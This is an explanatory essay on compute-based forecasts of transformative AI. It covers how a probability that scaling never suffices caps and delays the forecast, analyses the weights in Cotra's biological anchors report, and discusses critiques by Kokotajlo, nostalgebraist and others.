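# The probability that scaling current machine learning never reaches transformative AI

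## How a compute-based forecast can include "never"

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether through one very capable model or many narrower systems working together. Since 2020, several researchers have forecast when it will arrive by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system. They then project how much computation a developer could afford each year and look for the first year in which a developer could afford enough.

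The pattern comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, published a guide to the report in 2022 that gives two reasons for focusing on computation. Computation has a standard unit, which data and ideas lack. Also, many network designs that succeeded in the last fifteen years were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had the hardware to train them at large scale.

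Compute-based forecasts have trouble accounting for the possibility that no amount of computation would be enough because present methods lack something that scaling cannot supply. Anyone building such a forecast has to decide how to include that possibility, and that choice limits how high the forecast probability can be by 2050 or 2100.

### Compute against requirement

Training is the process in which a neural network adjusts its internal numbers over a vast number of examples or attempts at a task. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. Epoch AI counts only the final training run and leaves out the experiments that precede it. By this count, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, but its development probably took more computation when the experiments are included.

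The compute requirement is the least training compute that would produce transformative AI with the algorithms of a stated year, often 2020. Its value is unknown, so forecasters describe it with a probability distribution over many powers of ten. Better algorithms reduce the physical compute a developer needs. Forecasters can account for this by lowering the requirement each year or, equivalently, by holding it fixed and measuring training runs in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since the stated year.

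If C(t) is the largest training run that a developer can afford in year t, S(t) the efficiency gained by then, and R the requirement, transformative AI becomes possible in the first year when

C(t) × S(t) ≥ R.

Suppose R is 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Once algorithms have become a thousand times more efficient, a run of 10^32 FLOP is enough.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, lays out the same three quantities in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), but he forecasts AGI, which he defines as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation, made the comparison in dollars in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He estimated that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest human tasks would cost around a million trillion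 dollars. AI developers might one day spend a trillion dollars or more on a training run. If they spent one trillion, cheaper chips and better algorithms would have to cut the cost by a factor of a million.

The crossing marks only the year when transformative AI becomes possible. Karnofsky points out that a developer also has to arrange a huge number of attempts at the key tasks for the model to learn from, which could be prohibitively difficult even if the developer can afford the computing.

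A compute-based forecast can include "never" by assigning some probability to an infinite R, the compute required for transformative AI. Davidson describes the requirement distribution in Cotra's model as leaving room for a bucket in which "no amount would be enough". An infinite requirement stays infinite even after a thousandfold gain in efficiency. Cotra models algorithmic progress as a steady decline in a finite requirement, so her model can't represent a new idea that makes an impossible task possible with a large amount of compute, though real research can produce such ideas.

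### How large training runs are now

The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It was already the largest in September 2025, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Epoch AI can only count models that their developers have announced and whose compute it can estimate. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a more recent and higher figure from the New York Times, which put GPT-6 Astra at nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations. GPT-1 used 18 quintillion in 2018, so the number grew about fifty million times in eight years.

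The requirements that forecasters discuss are much further away. The table shows how far they are from Grok 4 and how long it would take to cover that distance at two steady growth rates. The faster rate, fivefold a year, is Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in training compute for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The slower rate, 3.3-fold a year, is Emberson's estimate in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* of the growth in the world's total AI computing capacity since 2022.

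| Training run | Multiple of Grok 4 | Orders of magnitude | Years at 5× a year | Years at 3.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 FLOP | 2 thousand | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| 10^35 FLOP | 200 million | 8.3 | 11.9 | 16.0 |
| 10^40 FLOP | 20 trillion | 13.3 | 19.0 | 25.7 |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Starting from GPT-6 Astra instead would take less than five months off each entry in the 5× column.

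Neither rate can last as long as the lower rows require without extraordinary spending. The largest runs have grown faster than the world's stock of chips by using a rising share of it, and that share cannot exceed 100%. Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 were equivalent to roughly 12 to 16 million Nvidia H100s, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had access to 20% to 30% of the total. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so all the world's AI chips, running at peak speed for a year on a single model, would have performed 4 or 5 × 10^29 FLOP. A run of 10^30 FLOP would have taken them two years or more, and a run of 10^35 FLOP about 200,000 years.

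These distances count physical operations, so they overstate the remaining gap to a requirement stated in 2020 algorithms. Recent disclosures suggest that they overstate it by a lot. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some leading models therefore needed under a fifth of the compute of Grok 4, a model from 2025. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's very largest models could still have used more. Nesov also guessed that techniques new in 2026 multiply effective compute by about three, so that 10^26 FLOP now achieves what 3 × 10^26 did shortly before.

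Measurements like these place C(t) × S(t) on the scale. They say much less about whether R is on the scale at all.

### Three claims behind "scaling will never get there"

A person who says that scaling will never produce transformative AI may mean that current methods fail at any scale. Current methods are the algorithms and architectures in use when a forecast was made, plus what researchers could design from them within a few years. The usual argument, as Karnofsky reports it, is that human brains reason in ways that trial-and-error training cannot reproduce, however large the model, and that AI systems that seem to understand are only imitating understanding through pattern recognition. He allows that this may prove correct but would not bet on it. He doubts that there is a stable line between very good pattern recognition and true understanding, since people's own reasoning often breaks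 down in unfamiliar settings. He also finds that critics who make this argument have a poor record of predicting which tasks AI systems would fail at.

"Never" can also mean (b), that a finite amount of compute would be enough but growth in spending, chips and algorithms stops short of it. Cotra builds such limits into her projections. Epoch AI's guide lists a cap on spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP and a fall in the price of computation that levels off after six orders of magnitude. Davidson notes that AI developers cannot keep raising the fraction of the world's chips they use for training, and that hardware may reach the limits of its present paradigm. If the requirement is 10^35 FLOP and effective compute levels off at 10^34, compute falls short by a factor of ten. Better chips or more spending could close that gap, but they would not help if (a) were true.

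The broadest meaning is (c), that no method ever produces transformative AI. Cotra treats the human brain as proof that general intelligence is physically possible, so (c) needs some other reason why nobody builds it. Researchers might never find a method. A permanent worldwide ban or a catastrophe that ended research would also make (c) true, even if current methods would have worked.

(c) does not follow from (a), though people often infer it. If today's methods have a fatal gap, researchers can look for other methods, with far more money, talent and hardware than their predecessors had. Karnofsky argues that people who think Cotra's dates are too early must show that transformative AI requires breakthroughs scientists cannot make in the coming decades, not just that it requires breakthroughs. According to Epoch AI, Cotra thinks her model understates the chance of transformative AI at distant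 dates, because by then the field will probably have found routes that do not depend on scaling 2020 algorithms.

How reassuring that is depends on the forecast's target date. A missing idea that takes thirty years to find would make little difference to a forecast for 2100 but would invalidate one for 2035.

### What a never probability does to the dates

Let q be the never probability: the probability a model gives to worlds where no amount of compute it considers is enough. Let G(t) be the forecast for year t if some amount of compute is enough. Then the cumulative forecast, the probability that transformative AI has arrived by year t, is

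F(t) = (1 − q) × G(t).

The formula adds the probabilities from two cases. With probability 1 − q, some amount of compute is enough for transformative AI, and the chance that it arrives by year t is G(t). With probability q, no amount is enough, and the chance of arrival is zero at every date. G accounts for claim (b), because it levels off below 100% if growth in effective compute stalls.

A forecaster might put G at 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. The last column assumes that G rises in a straight line between those years.

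| Never probability q | F(2050) | F(2100) | Ceiling | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 90% | 100% | 2050 |
| 10% | 45% | 81% | 90% | about 2057 |
| 25% | 37.5% | 67.5% | 75% | about 2071 |
| 50% | 25% | 45% | 50% | none |

The ceiling is the highest cumulative probability that a forecast can reach by a given date, whatever its other inputs. Since G cannot exceed 100%, the ceiling is 1 − q. If q is 25%, the forecast cannot exceed 75%, however cheap chips get, however large budgets grow and however fast algorithms become.

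The median date is the year in which F reaches 50%, which requires G to reach 0.5 / (1 − q). That is 55.6% when q is 10% and 66.7% when q is 25%. Once q passes about 44%, the median moves beyond 2100. When q is 50%, G would have to reach 100%, which this forecaster's G does not do. Later percentiles are even more sensitive to q. When q is just 10%, F reaches 90% only when G reaches 100%, if G ever does. Epoch AI's table of Cotra's results gives 2031 as the 10% date, 2052 as the 50% date, and "after 2100" as the 90% date.

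A given q lowers the forecast by more percentage points at later dates. A q of 10% lowers the probability by five points for 2050 and nine points for 2100, but by less than one point for an early date when G is 8%. Two people can therefore disagree sharply about q and give nearly the same odds for the next few years.

The reasoning above assumes that raising q takes probability evenly from every finite requirement, but it could take more from some than from others. A forecaster may decide that the 10% she had placed around 10^40 FLOP belongs under "never". If nobody could have afforded 10^40 FLOP by 2050 anyway, her probability for 2050 stays the same. Her forecast changes only for later dates, when such runs would have become affordable.

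The formula also counts no arrivals by other methods. To allow for them, let H(t) be the chance that some different approach succeeds by year t in the worlds where current methods fail:

F(t) = (1 − q) × G(t) + q × H(t).

If q is 25% and H is 40% by 2100, the forecast for that year rises from 67.5% to 77.5%, above the old ceiling. The forecast reduces to claim (c) if H stays at zero forever. A forecaster who uses the shorter formula for an all-things-considered forecast (a final probability that also allows for the model being wrong) assumes that H is zero, perhaps unintentionally.

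Each year that passes without transformative AI raises q, because it rules out some of the scenarios in which transformative AI arrives and none of those in which it never does. For the forecaster who starts with a q of 10%, reaching 2050 without it would raise q to 10 / 55, or 18%. Reaching 2100 without it would raise q to 10 / 19, or 53%.

### Long tails and rescaled curves

Some forecasters avoid the word "never" and instead assign probability to enormous but finite compute requirements. Suppose one forecaster puts 10% on requirements between 10^45 and 10^60 FLOP, another puts the same 10% on "no amount", and they otherwise agree, including that effective compute will reach 10^42 FLOP by 2100. Their published curves up to 2100 will be identical. If chips then turn out to be a million times cheaper than either expected, the first forecast will rise because some of the requirements in its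 10% come within reach, while the 10% in the second forecast will be unaffected. Cotra reserves 10% for requirements beyond her Evolution Anchor, the roughly 10^41 FLOP that animal nervous systems performed over evolution, and that 10% could represent either very large finite requirements or "no amount".

Rescaling changes the published numbers. A modeller simulates many futures, discards those that reach 2100 without transformative AI, and divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they sum to one. The question of whether to rescale arises for Epoch AI's Direct Approach, where 9% of simulations have no arrival by 2100. The rescaled curve is a legitimate forecast, but only of when transformative AI will arrive if it arrives this century.

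Rescaling the table above means dividing F(2050) by F(2100). When q, the probability of never, is zero, this gives 50 / 90, or 55.6%. When q is 10%, it gives 45 / 81, which is also 55.6%, and the rows for 25% and 50% give the same result because the factor 1 − q cancels. A forecaster who is certain that current methods will work at some scale and one who gives them a 50% chance therefore publish the same rescaled curve, with a median a few years before 2050, and a reader who has only the curve cannot tell which forecaster produced it.

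## Cotra's 2020 report: 10% beyond the compute of evolution

Cotra did not rescale her forecast to exclude the possibility that scaling never reaches transformative AI, so that possibility lowers her published probabilities. Her best-guess model gives transformative AI a 78% chance of arriving by 2100. Part of the remaining 22% comes from the 10% she reserves for compute requirements beyond the Evolution Anchor, her largest estimate. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) presents the estimates and the 10% in the third of its four parts and converts them into dates in the fourth.

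### Six hypotheses about the requirement

Nobody had trained a transformative model by 2020, so Cotra, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate how much compute training one would take. She built six probability distributions for this amount and called them hypotheses.

Three of them assume the same kind of finished model. It performs about 10^16 FLOP for each second of thought, ten times Cotra's estimate for the human brain, and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The training compute is then

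compute per second × length of one attempt × number of attempts.

The number of attempts grows with roughly the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, a relationship Cotra took from existing networks. The length of one attempt, which she calls the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether it did well. Cotra describes this as her biggest source of uncertainty, with plausible values from one second to several years. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once. Feedback on whether a model learns new skills as efficiently as a person does may come much later, because evolution probably selected for that ability over whole generations. Trainers might have to run a model through months or years of subjective time to see whether one version learns better than another. Cotra split the range into Short, Medium and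 Long Horizon hypotheses, centred on about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year.

The Lifetime Anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP that one human brain uses from birth to age 32, and multiplies it by about a thousand because neural networks need far more data than people do. The Genome Anchor keeps the brain-sized computation and the long attempts but has only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. The Evolution Anchor uses the computation of all animal nervous systems.

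| Hypothesis | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime Anchor | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short Horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome Anchor | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
| Medium Horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long Horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution Anchor | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| Larger than all of these | none given | 10% | 100% |

The Lifetime Anchor's median in the table is corrected for the absence of transformative models so far. If 10^24 FLOP were enough, some company would probably have trained one already. Cotra therefore gave no probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP, the amount DeepMind had used for its StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, and reduced the probability between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the probability from the Lifetime Anchor and about 10% from the Short Horizon hypothesis.

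Cotra chose the weights mostly from the top down. She first gave a 90% chance that the compute in the Evolution Anchor, or less, would be enough, then an 80% chance for the compute in the Long Horizon hypothesis, or less, and divided the rest by how plausible each hypothesis seemed. The Long Horizon hypothesis is her cautious default because it assumes that researchers find no way to shorten the attempts. She thinks the Medium Horizon hypothesis is more likely, since human feedback, imitation of experts and breaking long tasks into short steps could all shorten the horizon.

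These are judgements, and Cotra thinks a reasonable person could put the 80% as low as about a third. That would leave two thirds to divide between the Evolution Anchor and the catch-all, the part of the distribution for "more than any of the listed hypotheses predict".

### How much computation evolution did

The Evolution Anchor is the product of two rough numbers. The first animals with neurons lived about 600 million years ago, which is on the order of 10^16 seconds. For the computation going on at any moment, Cotra took the nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical animal. About 10^21 animals were alive at a time, and each performed about 10^4 FLOP per second, so together they performed 10^25 FLOP per second. Multiplying gives

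10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP.

The second number depends less on the choice of animal than it might seem. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP per second each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, close to the nematodes' total.

Cotra's hypothesis based on this estimate spreads probability over many orders of magnitude around 10^41, with a longer tail toward smaller values because engineers might improve on natural selection. The median is still 10^41, so half of the probability lies above the estimated compute of evolution.

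Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, estimated the same quantity by working out how much computation the total energy that the Earth received from the Sun could have powered. Ege Erdil had already done this using Landauer's principle, which sets the theoretical minimum energy for a computation, and got 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt thought that living things fell far short of that limit. Using the human brain's rate of turning energy into computation, they got 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and using the whole body's rate, they got about 2 × 10^40. They regard the lower figure as an upper bound, because most organisms probably compute less per unit of energy than people do.

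Their figure is about a fifth of Cotra's. Because the hypothesis is so wide and has a weight of 10%, using their figure would raise the forecast for 2100 by only about half a percentage point.

Other proposed corrections, some much larger, add the compute needed to simulate the environment in which animals evolved, which the anchor leaves out because it counts only neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt collected several estimates of this compute. Nuño Sempere's ranges from 5 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^29 FLOP or more, and those values are negligible next to the anchor's 10^41. Simulating the whole Earth at the level of molecules would take about 10^60. Commenters on *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* disagreed about whether the environment would take a larger share of the compute under this hypothesis than under the others. Anyone who believes that molecular detail is necessary should in effect move the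 Evolution Anchor's 10% into the catch-all, since nobody will be able to run 10^60 FLOP this century, which would raise their probability that scaling never reaches transformative AI to 20%.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander gives 10^45 FLOP for the computation done by all animal brains over evolution, compared with Cotra's 10^41. The higher number matches Erdil's calculation from Landauer's principle. The difference affects the dates because 10^41 FLOP is about the most that anyone can afford by 2100 in Cotra's model, and 10^45 is ten thousand times more.

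### Why 10% lies beyond evolution

Cotra estimates a 10% probability that transformative AI requires more compute than the Evolution Anchor hypothesis predicts. She assumes developers have the data and training environments they need, so the 10% covers only failures of the methods themselves. She thinks 25% would also be defensible. She does not see how anyone would defend 50% or more, though she acknowledges she may be missing an argument.

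Cotra argues in part that machine learning has already produced some skills far more efficiently than evolution did. AlphaStar's training took 10^23 FLOP, an amount of computation that animal nervous systems together performed in well under a second. AlphaStar could play StarCraft, but if machine learning were only as efficient as evolution, it should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably similar to tiny jellyfish. Other networks recognised objects and controlled robot limbs, abilities that evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

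Evolution was also wasteful in ways that engineers could avoid. Food supply limited the number of animals alive at any time, but that number was probably still much larger than a search for intelligence needs. Survival also depended heavily on luck, while researchers could design an environment that tests directly for the abilities they want.

Third, Cotra gives little weight to confident predictions that a training run of 10^41 FLOP would fail, because most researchers who doubt that machine learning will produce transformative AI have never considered a run of that size. It would be almost twenty orders of magnitude larger than anything a developer could reasonably afford in 2020. It could train a model a hundred million times larger than any existing one, on far more data than current trends suggest it would need.

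This last argument is a good one against a 50% probability that scaling never reaches transformative AI. It does not help much in choosing between 10% and 25%, though, if experts cannot know whether such a run would work. The AlphaStar evidence is also about particular skills, while Cotra believed that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. The models of 2020 had not clearly shown they could do this.

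Cotra sees two likely explanations if the compute requirement is above the Long Horizon hypothesis. They would have to hold in a more extreme form for a requirement above the Evolution Anchor.

One explanation is that optimisation fails. Researchers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in whichever direction reduces the model's errors. Some setting of a large network's parameters might produce a transformative model, but training might always end at a worse setting that no small change improves. If so, current methods might fail at any scale.

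The other explanation is that her estimates are too low. The methods would work with a finite amount of compute, but the model might have to be many orders of magnitude larger than the brain, or the training might take far more experience than she assumed.

Cotra found no strong reason to be confident in either explanation. Simple forms of gradient descent had already produced many useful abilities, including language use, which many transformative tasks need. She thought that models might learn slowly only because they were still too small. She estimated that the models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and substantially less capable than mice, and their actual abilities did not obviously contradict this.

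Events since then have made the first explanation less likely. Astral Codex Ten notes that AI improved after 2020 mainly through more compute, and that the relationships between compute and performance mostly held. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete half of the tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. This is strong evidence that gradient descent has not got stuck at the level of 2020, though it could still get stuck later.

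Another effect, however, slightly raises the catch-all probability. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, ten times the Lifetime Anchor's median. A forecaster who concludes that the Lifetime Anchor has failed, removes its 5% weight, and changes nothing else would raise the catch-all from 10% to 10 / 95, or 10.5%.

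### The dummy distribution and the rule behind the dates

Cotra's chart of the requirement shows seven coloured distributions, one for each of her six hypotheses and a "dummy distribution" for the catch-all. Her plotting software scales whatever it draws to a total area of 1, so a chart of the six hypotheses alone would have hidden the missing 10%. She therefore added an arbitrary shape that takes up a tenth of the area. Its position on the axis is not her guess at how much compute the hard case would need, and the calculation of the dates does not use it.

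To estimate dates, Cotra needs some rule for the 10%. In Part 3, she makes the "somewhat conservative assumption" that transformative AI will not arrive this century if it requires more compute than the Evolution Anchor. In the previous section's notation, q stays at 10% and the ceiling is 90%.

The spreadsheet that calculates the dates is more flexible because it has separate cells for the probability that scaling never reaches transformative AI, one for 2025 and one for 2100. In a copy that someone later filled with other forecasters' inputs, the two values are 10% and 3%.

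The declining rule is very likely the one behind the published dates. The copy changes the inputs for chip prices, spending and the pace of algorithmic progress, because the forecasters had answered questions about those. It keeps Cotra's weights for the six hypotheses, her cap on chip prices and her limits on the total algorithmic gain, so the 3% is probably also hers. Part 4 also gives a reason for the decline. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Cotra distinguishes steady improvement of existing algorithms from "breakthrough" progress, which makes an impossible or astronomically expensive task broadly feasible.

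Steady improvement cannot make an infinite compute requirement finite, so Cotra accounts for breakthroughs separately, by lowering the probability that 2020 methods would never be enough. The spreadsheet divides the seven points removed from that probability among the six hypotheses in proportion to their weights, so the Medium Horizon hypothesis, for example, rises from 30% to 32.3% by 2100. In effect, if 2020 methods would never have been enough, a breakthrough leaves researchers where they would be had those methods been adequate all along.

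A fall from 10% to 3% means that, if 2020 methods fail even with the compute of evolution, researchers have a 70% chance of finding a method that works by 2100. Spread evenly over 75 years, that is about 1.6% a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, expected a new paradigm to arrive much sooner.

The published figure of 78% for 2100 is compatible with either rule. If q stays at 10%, the compute required by the six hypotheses would need to be affordable with an average probability of 87%. If q falls to 3%, that average would need to be 80%. If the declining rule produced the 78%, the stricter rule described in Part 3 would give 72%.

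### What a developer could afford in 2100

Cotra's best-guess projection limits the price of computation, spending and algorithmic progress, and all of these limits take effect well before 2100.

Cotra's report caps the computation a dollar can buy at 10^24 FLOP. It starts from 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025 and assumes that the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years. At that rate, the price would reach the limit around 2078, after a 2.5-million-fold improvement.

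The spending limit is 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which produced about $21 trillion in 2020. At 3% growth a year, its GDP reaches about $220 trillion in 2100, which makes the limit $2.2 trillion. In Cotra's forecast, spending starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles about every two years, reaching the limit in the 2040s.

Multiplying the two limits gives the largest affordable run in 2100:

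10^24 FLOP per dollar × $2.2 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^36 FLOP.

That is about five million times what all the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 could perform in a year.

Cotra limits algorithmic progress separately for each hypothesis, allowing the most where the starting compute requirement is highest, because there is more inefficiency to remove. The Evolution Anchor's requirement halves every two years and can fall by five orders of magnitude, which would take about 33 years, while the Lifetime Anchor's can fall by only two orders of magnitude.

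| Hypothesis | Median requirement, 2020 (FLOP) | Median requirement, 2100 (FLOP) | Affordable run in 2100 as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime Anchor | 10^28 | 10^26 | 20 billion |
| Short Horizon | 10^31 | 3 × 10^29 | 7 million |
| Genome Anchor | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^30 | 700,000 |
| Medium Horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^31 | 70,000 |
| Long Horizon | 10^38 | 10^34 | 200 |
| Evolution Anchor | 10^41 | 10^36 | 2 |

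For the Evolution Anchor, an affordable run of 2 × 10^36 FLOP and an algorithmic gain of 10^5 are together equivalent to 2 × 10^41 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, only twice the computation of evolution. The model's limit therefore falls at about the middle of the hypothesis, and roughly half of its 10% probability is still out of reach in 2100.

The catch-all begins above 10^41 FLOP, because Cotra counts a hypothesis as correct if the requirement falls well within its distribution, and the Evolution Anchor's distribution extends several orders of magnitude past that figure. Under her limits, nobody can afford a requirement in the catch-all by 2100, even if it is finite. She therefore assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century in that case, which is conservative only because it ignores breakthroughs and the chance that the limits are wrong.

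The limits could well be wrong. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* simulated the size of the largest training runs and reached about 10^43 FLOP by 2080, with a range from 10^39 to 10^48. Even without counting algorithmic progress, this estimate exceeds the medians of all six hypotheses. It is also about ten million times Cotra's maximum for 2100. If Epoch AI were right, nearly all of the finite requirements in Cotra's distribution would become affordable, and the catch-all would account for most of the remaining probability. The projection was too low for 2025. It put the largest run at 10^25.9 FLOP and the top of its range at 10^26.1, but Grok 4 took 10^26.7.

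### The forecast for 2036, 2050 and 2100

Cotra's best-guess model gives an 18% chance that the compute for transformative AI is affordable by 2036, about 46% by 2050 and about 78% by 2100. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the model reaches 50% in 2052, but Cotra's overall median was 2050 after she considered what the model leaves out.

The table shows how much of this depends on the 10%. It keeps the probability that scaling never reaches transformative AI fixed over time, as Part 3 describes, and changes nothing else.

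| Never probability | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 51% | 87% |
| 10% (Cotra) | 18% | 46% | 78% |
| 25% (defensible, in her view) | 15% | 38% | 65% |
| 50% (not defensible, in her view) | 10% | 26% | 43% |

Raising the never probability from 10% to 25% lowers the forecast for 2036 by three percentage points and the forecast for 2100 by thirteen. It also delays the median by a decade or more, because the cumulative probability is rising slowly by then. Removing the never probability altogether moves the median only from 2052 to about 2050.

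Cotra's forecast leaves a 22% chance that transformative AI does not arrive by 2100. The catch-all accounts for ten of those percentage points under the fixed rule and three under the declining rule. The other 12 or 19 points cover cases where the compute required is finite but developers still cannot afford it. Under both rules, her model assigns more probability to compute falling short by 2100 than to current methods failing outright.

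Cotra moved her median to 2040 in August 2022. She must have come to expect a lower compute requirement or faster growth in effective compute, because even cutting the probability of never reaching transformative AI to zero would have brought the median forward by only about two years. If that probability stayed at 10%, a median of 2040 implies a 56% chance of transformative AI by then in the remaining cases. In the 2020 model, the corresponding figure was 51% by 2050.

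The effective compute developers have reached supports a date for transformative AI earlier than the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the original forecast's error to algorithmic progress, which was about threefold a year, while Cotra had assumed about 1.3-fold.

### Does the result rest on Moore's law?

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model is mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, will continue. If chips keep getting cheaper for long enough, developers will eventually be able to afford any finite amount of compute, even enough to simulate all animal evolution. The choice of biological anchors would then matter much less than it seems.

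In Cotra's model, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 is 34% if the price of computation never falls, 52% if it falls about 900-fold, and 78% if it falls almost ten-million-fold, as she assumes. Each tenfold fall adds about six points. The increase is smooth because the model spreads its estimate of the computation required over about twenty orders of magnitude. Overestimating the total fall in price by two orders of magnitude would lower the 2100 figure by about as much as raising the probability that scaling never reaches transformative AI from 10% to 25%.

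In reply, Scott Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor strikes the Earth, and that a model can still usefully show what follows from them. He adds that AI seems likely to reach the level of human professionals before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption has mattered little. He agrees with nostalgebraist that a complicated model can depend on one or two poorly researched inputs, though he thinks the important one turned out to be algorithmic progress.

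This reply is convincing for the next decade or two. The growth in compute since 2020 came mostly from spending, and a developer who needs only a few more orders of magnitude can get some of them by spending more. The reply is weaker for the 2100 forecast. Someone who thinks the requirement is around 10^38 FLOP needs chips to improve for many more decades. If chips stop improving, their forecast levels off just as it would with a higher probability of never.

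### A trillion times more compute

The philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo thought that Cotra had put too much probability on high compute requirements. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he imagines that every computer became a trillion times faster in 2016. By 2020, DeepMind would then have spent 10^35 FLOP on a project like AlphaStar instead of 10^23. He asks for the probability that some project would have produced transformative AI by the end of 2020, which is the same as the probability that transformative AI would require 10^35 FLOP or less with 2020 algorithms.

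Kokotajlo describes five things that researchers could build. The first is a game-playing agent the size of a human brain, trained on 30,000 different games and on predicting the whole internet. The second is a language model with a million times as many parameters as GPT-3, which breaks tasks into steps and calls copies of itself to do them. The third is an evolutionary search for better engineering designs, and the fourth is a search over simulated human brains. The fifth, which he calls Crystal Nights, reruns evolution in a virtual world. It has only a millionth of the 10^41 FLOP in Cotra's estimate, but Kokotajlo thinks that researchers could make up much of the difference by starting with large-brained animals, reducing the energy that large brains need, and rewarding reasoning directly.

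He answers 90%, and says he would answer 99% if he did not allow for other people's disagreement. Cotra's distribution implies about 50%. He calculates that raising this to 80% would move her median about ten years earlier, to around 2040.

Kokotajlo gives a 90% probability that 10^35 FLOP or less would be enough, which leaves 10% for everything above that, including the case where no amount is enough. Cotra gives the same range about 50%, including 10 points for the catch-all. Most of their disagreement is therefore about large finite requirements. Kokotajlo regards the strict form of "never" as false, because a large enough network can approximate any function and a wide enough search would eventually find the right one. He thinks the useful question is whether a large but not astronomical amount of compute would be enough.

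All five projects would have to fall short for 10^35 FLOP not to be enough, which is a good reason to doubt a 50% chance of failure. But their failures could have a common cause. If gradient descent cannot find models that learn as efficiently as people, the game-playing agent and the giant language model would both fail, leaving only the projects that search more blindly. Kokotajlo later acknowledged that some people he had spoken to gave a trillionfold increase in compute less than an 80% chance of being enough, and he listed reasons why it might not be. One was that the improvement from scaling might level off, as it arguably did for an older type of network.

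The thought experiment also gives little evidence about how far below 10^35 the compute requirement lies. It shifts probability from higher requirements toward 10^35, which developers might not be able to afford for decades. An argument for transformative AI in the next few years needs evidence that less compute would be enough.

Kokotajlo kept Cotra's framework but replaced her biological estimates with his own. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that this concedes the main point, because the compute requirement was the hard part of the forecast and Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, is kinder to the biological estimates. He finds that the highest and lowest roughly cancel, so using only the Medium Horizon hypothesis, which assumes a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the result. This is true of the median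 date, but the forecast probability for 2100 would still rise, because the training run affordable by then is 70,000 times that hypothesis's median requirement.

### Data, environments and attempts

Critics also often object that developers need researchers, data and training environments as well as compute. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific weaknesses that critics have found but still considers the method useful.

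Defenders reply that the framework assumes compute is the bottleneck, not that compute is sufficient. A developer spending billions of dollars on one training run can probably also pay for the data and the people. Many different tasks would also be transformative if AI could do them, and a shortage of data or researchers would have to affect all of them for compute not to be the bottleneck.

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra named data and environments as the main reason transformative AI might come later than her model suggests, since compute could be affordable while those were missing. She thought such errors, in either direction, were probably smaller than the uncertainty already in the model.

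The 10% does not cover the possibility that this judgement is wrong, because she estimated it assuming that the data and environments would be available. A reader who thinks there is, for example, a 10% chance that developers never obtain them would multiply the forecast by 0.9 again. This lowers the ceiling under the fixed rule from 90% to 81%, and the forecast for 2100 from 78% to 70%.

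## Davidson's 2021 priors: a starting probability that AGI is impossible

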